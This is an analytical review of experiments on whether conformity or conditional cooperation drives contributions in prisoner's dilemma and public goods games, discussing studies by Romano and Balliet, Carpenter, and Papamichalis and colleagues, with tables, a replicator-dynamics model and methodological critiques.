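When people give more to those who give, they may be following the crowd or returning a favour. Romano and Balliet (2017) tested these two explanations against each other in three online studies of about 700 people each. Each participant joined five others, who were supposedly online at the same time, in an imaginary survival task meant to build group feeling, then played a single prisoner's dilemma with an outsider, Person B. Both players had 100 lottery tickets and could give any number to the other, and every ticket given counted double. Before deciding, the participant saw how the five group-mates had treated B and how B had treated them.

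In the first study, participants gave these average numbers of tickets:

| | B had given nearly everything | B had given almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Group-mates had given nearly everything | 70 | 13 |
| Group-mates had given almost nothing | 35 | 25 |

When the two influences conflicted, people gave 35 tickets to a generous B whom their group had treated badly, and 13 to a selfish B whom their group had treated well. The right-hand column fits conformity even less well, because participants gave a selfish B less when their own group had been generous. Perhaps a person who takes from generous people looks worse than one who is selfish in response to selfishness.

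In the second study, some participants saw only what their group had done and not B's record. They gave 55 tickets if the group had been generous and 22 if it hadn't, a far larger effect of the group than before. But they also expected B to give more if the group had been generous, 53 tickets rather than 22. Much of the apparent conformity therefore came from participants using the group's behaviour to guess what B would do.

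The third study added a high-status member to the group and let half the participants decide anonymously. Reciprocity still had a narrow lead, 32 tickets to 27. Across all three studies, its advantage was about a third of a standard deviation (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.64).

Romano and Balliet think that concern for one's reputation partly explains the conformity they did find, because people who reported more of this concern followed the group more. But hiding people's choices from the group made no difference, which doesn't support this explanation. They also asked about reputation after the decision, when people who had followed the group may have been looking for a reason for their choice. People who felt strongly committed to the group also followed it more, as the theory of cultural group selection suggests.

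The stakes were tiny, since all 100 tickets together gave a 1 per cent chance of winning $2, worth two cents on average. The group-mates always agreed with each other, so the studies can compare unanimous groups that made opposite choices but can't show whether people copy the majority in a divided group more than proportionally.

### Carpenter's test of faster free riding

*When in Rome* (Carpenter, 2004) studies how conformity affects contributions. It starts from a model in which groups of five play a public goods game. Each player has 20 units, and each unit contributed returns 0.75 to every member. A player who contributes all 20 units gets only 15 of them back, a net loss of 5 whatever the others do. Under the replicator equation, the share of cooperators, x, therefore declines at the rate 5x(1 − x).

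Carpenter then added conformity, with weight α, through the function 60p² − 20p − 40p³, where p is the share of free riders. It looks arbitrary, but it factors into 20p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is the familiar cubic term. Written for cooperators, the whole model is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[−5(1 − α) + 20α(2x − 1)].

Dividing the bracket by 20 gives the public goods equation for r = 3.75 and five players, with a payoff scale equal to the cost of cooperating. Carpenter used α = 0.5, which puts the tipping point at 62.5 per cent cooperators. Compared with the rate without conformity, cooperation falls half as fast when 50 per cent of the population cooperates and 1.7 times as fast when 20 per cent does.

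Contributions in public goods experiments usually start at around half the endowment, which is below this tipping point. Carpenter therefore predicted that conformity would make free riding grow more slowly at first and faster as the game went on.

The experiment used the same payoffs and had 165 participants in ten sessions, who earned $16.14 on average. In each of ten periods, the computer shuffled everyone in a session into new groups of five. In the control sessions, people learned their own payoff and the group's total contribution. In the "monitor" sessions, they also saw what each group member had contributed, without names, so they could tell what most people were doing. The total alone didn't show this, because 50 could come from five people who gave 10 each, or from two who gave 20, one who gave 10 and two who gave nothing.

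Contributions began at about half the endowment in both treatments, but free riding then grew faster in the monitor sessions, and people in those sessions kept more overall (Wilcoxon test, p = 0.03). This p-value is probably too small, because Carpenter treated each session's average in each period as a separate observation, although the ten periods of a session involve the same people. Each treatment had only five independent sessions.

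People in the monitor sessions also behaved more alike. These are the variances in the number of units kept:

| Period | Group total only | Individual contributions visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| 5 | 43.3 | 35.8 |
| 9 | 53.4 | 42.1 |
| 10 | 56.5 | 29.5 |

By the last period, many people in the control sessions were keeping nothing and many others were keeping 15 units. In the monitor sessions, the most common choice was still to keep half, as it had been in period 1. The variance there was lower in every period, but it also rose for most of the game and fell sharply only at the end, so the evidence that people converged depends heavily on one period.

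Carpenter also used what had happened in the previous period to estimate how much each person kept. When people can give any amount, there is no single definition of a free rider, so Carpenter used three. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Effect on units kept | Free riders give up to ¼ | Up to ⅓ | Up to ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of free riders in the group | 4.27 (1.07) | 4.75 (1.03) | 4.39 (1.25) |
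| Extra effect in monitor sessions | 0.21 (0.13) | 0.25 (0.12) | 0.48 (0.18) |
| Free riders' payoff advantage | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.19 (0.06) | 0.35 (0.14) |
| Extra effect in monitor sessions | 0.37 (1.55) | 0.16 (1.17) | 0.42 (1.68) |
| Units the person kept last time | 0.32 (0.04) | 0.30 (0.04) | 0.32 (0.04) |

Moving from a group with no free riders to one full of them raised the amount a person kept next time by 4 to 5 units out of 20. Seeing individual contributions added at most half a unit to this. On the loosest definition of free riding, Carpenter describes the effect of conformity as about 10 per cent stronger in the monitor sessions, where people could see what most others were doing. Copying a visible majority therefore can't explain most of the reaction. The regression also assumes that the reaction grows linearly with the share of free riders, so it can't distinguish proportional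 copying from the cubic term in the model.

### Other explanations for Carpenter's result

Payoff-based imitation, as well as conformity, could have sped up free riding in the monitor sessions. Everyone in a group gets the same amount from the pot, so whoever contributed least earned most. By showing individual contributions, Carpenter also showed people who was earning most, which made both kinds of copying easier. Carpenter tested whether the payoff advantage of free riders mattered more in the monitor sessions and found no significant difference, but the standard errors for this test are several times larger than the estimated effects. The payoff measure was also an average over the whole session, which no player could see.

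Confusion is another possible explanation. Carpenter cites an estimate that it accounts for 54 per cent of contributions in such games, and suggests that confused people look to the majority for clues. But a confused player may need to see only one person keep everything to realise that this is allowed and pays well. Free riding would then spread faster without anyone following a majority.

Carpenter argues that reciprocity can't be the cause, because the groups changed every period and it makes no sense to punish strangers for what other people did. That rules out revenge on particular people, but conditional cooperators may also be acting on what they expect others to do. Each session had only 15 or 20 people, so a stingy group is good evidence that the next one will be stingy too. On average, about one of a player's four group-mates would be in their next group. Carpenter also notes that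 free riding grows even when people know they'll never meet again. This is a better argument against revenge, but expectations could still be the cause.

Carpenter suggests that the first round set a norm of contributing half, and that people who could see each other's contributions moved towards it. This fits Denton and colleagues' idea of conformity to popular values, but a norm of giving half ought to have held contributions up. In the binary model, conformity speeds the collapse by drawing people towards full free riding. In the experiment, average contributions fell faster than in the control, yet half remained the most popular choice. Both findings can be true, since the people who didn't give half may have moved further towards keeping everything, but one conformist mechanism doesn't easily explain both.

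### Two paths in Honduran villages

If conformity creates a tipping point, similar groups should end up with very different levels of cooperation. Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, report something like this from public goods games with 2,591 people in 134 villages. Players stayed in the same anonymous group of five for ten rounds. In each round, every player had 12 lempiras, and the experimenters doubled whatever went into the pot (r = 2) and shared it equally. A session paid between 98 and 290 lempiras, in a region where people earn about 50 a day.

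Average contributions fell from just over 7 lempiras to about 6, while the variance rose by nearly a quarter. The number of people who gave nothing rose from 165 to 224, but the number who gave everything hardly changed. Papamichalis and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each player is in one of two hidden states, a low one in which they contribute about 4 lempiras and a high one in which they contribute about 9. Players rarely moved between the states. At the estimated rates, 79 per cent of players in the high state and 92 per cent of those in the low state would stay there through all ten rounds. Villages tended to finish with high contributions if at least 60 per cent of their players had started above 5.75 lempiras.

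Several details suggest that this isn't bistability, although it sounds like it. The first is that players who gave less than 5.75 lempiras tended to raise their contributions in the next round, and players who gave more tended to lower them. Papamichalis and colleagues call 5.75 lempiras both a tipping point and an attractor, but only "attractor" fits, because contributions moved toward that amount and would move away from a tipping point.

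The 60 per cent threshold for villages could arise without any influence between players. Of the 1,527 people who gave at least 6 lempiras in the first round, 69 per cent also gave at least 6 in the last, compared with 18 per cent of the 1,064 who started lower. If each person had those odds whatever anyone else did, and a share s of a village started high, the expected share finishing high would be 0.18 + 0.51s. This passes one half when s is about 63 per cent, which is inside the reported confidence interval of 55 to 64 per cent. In a village with 20 players, the chance that most of them finish high would rise from about 7 per cent if 8 people start high to about 74 per cent if 16 do. Only a steeper rise than this would be evidence that people were influencing one another.

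Players also interacted only within their own group of five, so a village-wide threshold can't come from the game itself unless it is just the sum of what happened in three or four separate groups. If conformity were responsible, the groups would be the natural place to look for it, but the main evidence for two paths concerns individual players. Papamichalis and colleagues found that most of the unexplained variation was between individuals and little was between villages, as one would expect if some people are consistently more generous than others.

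Estimates of how players affected each other differ greatly. In one model, the average contribution of a player's group-mates in the previous round had no detectable effect on the player's own contribution. In another, a player gave 1.01 lempiras more for each extra lempira that the others had given on average. The second estimate uses what group-mates gave two rounds earlier to separate cause from coincidence. This works only if that earlier round affected the player only through the round in between, which is doubtful when the player also saw the earlier outcome. Even a one-for-one response isn't conformist, because it would keep a group at its current level.

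Papamichalis and colleagues' own theory is close to the opposite of conformity. Players in their model get some satisfaction from giving and dislike contributing the same amount as the others did in the previous round. If this dislike is strong enough, players who give slightly more or slightly less than the common amount are better off than those who give exactly that amount, so the population splits into two groups.

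A conformist explanation would also require three quarters of all updates to follow the majority, assuming the well-mixed model with r = 2 and a tipping point of 60 per cent. Nothing in the other experiments suggests a figure that high for costly cooperation. Players in Honduras saw only their group's outcome, like those in Carpenter's control sessions, so they couldn't have known what most of their group was doing.

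Papamichalis and colleagues recommend getting well-connected villagers to contribute early. Players with more friends gave more, by about 0.03 lempiras per friend, but the experimenters didn't vary who contributed first, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advice would work.

### Why the data rarely separate conformity from conditional cooperation

In a group that stays together, players can tell from last round's contributions what is common, how well the others have treated them, and how the others are likely to behave next. A conformist, a reciprocator and someone who wants to avoid being the only contributor will all give more after a generous round and less after a stingy one. A correlation between a person's contributions and the group's therefore can't distinguish these motives, however many people take part.

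Experiments often tell players only the group's total or average. That is enough for someone who matches the average, but a conformist needs to know how many people chose each option. If players never learn this, conformity in the narrow sense can't operate, and any response to the group must be something else.

Romano and Balliet partly separated conformity from reciprocity by using different people for the group that participants could conform to and the partner they could repay. Bardsley and Sausgruber did the same by showing people what strangers gave to another pot. With both designs, researchers also need to ask participants what they expect others to do, because Romano and Balliet's participants used the group's behaviour to predict their partner's.

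Another way would be to hold the total fixed and change who gives what. Suppose a player with 20 units sees three group-mates give 20 each and the fourth give nothing in one round, and all four give 15 in another. The total is 60 in both rounds, so a player who matches the average would give 15 each time. A conformist would give 20 in the first round and 15 in the second. Someone who copies the highest earner would give nothing in the first round, because the group-mate who gave nothing earned the most. People in Carpenter's monitor sessions saw distributions like these, but only those that happened to arise, and the regressions reduced each one to its share of free riders.
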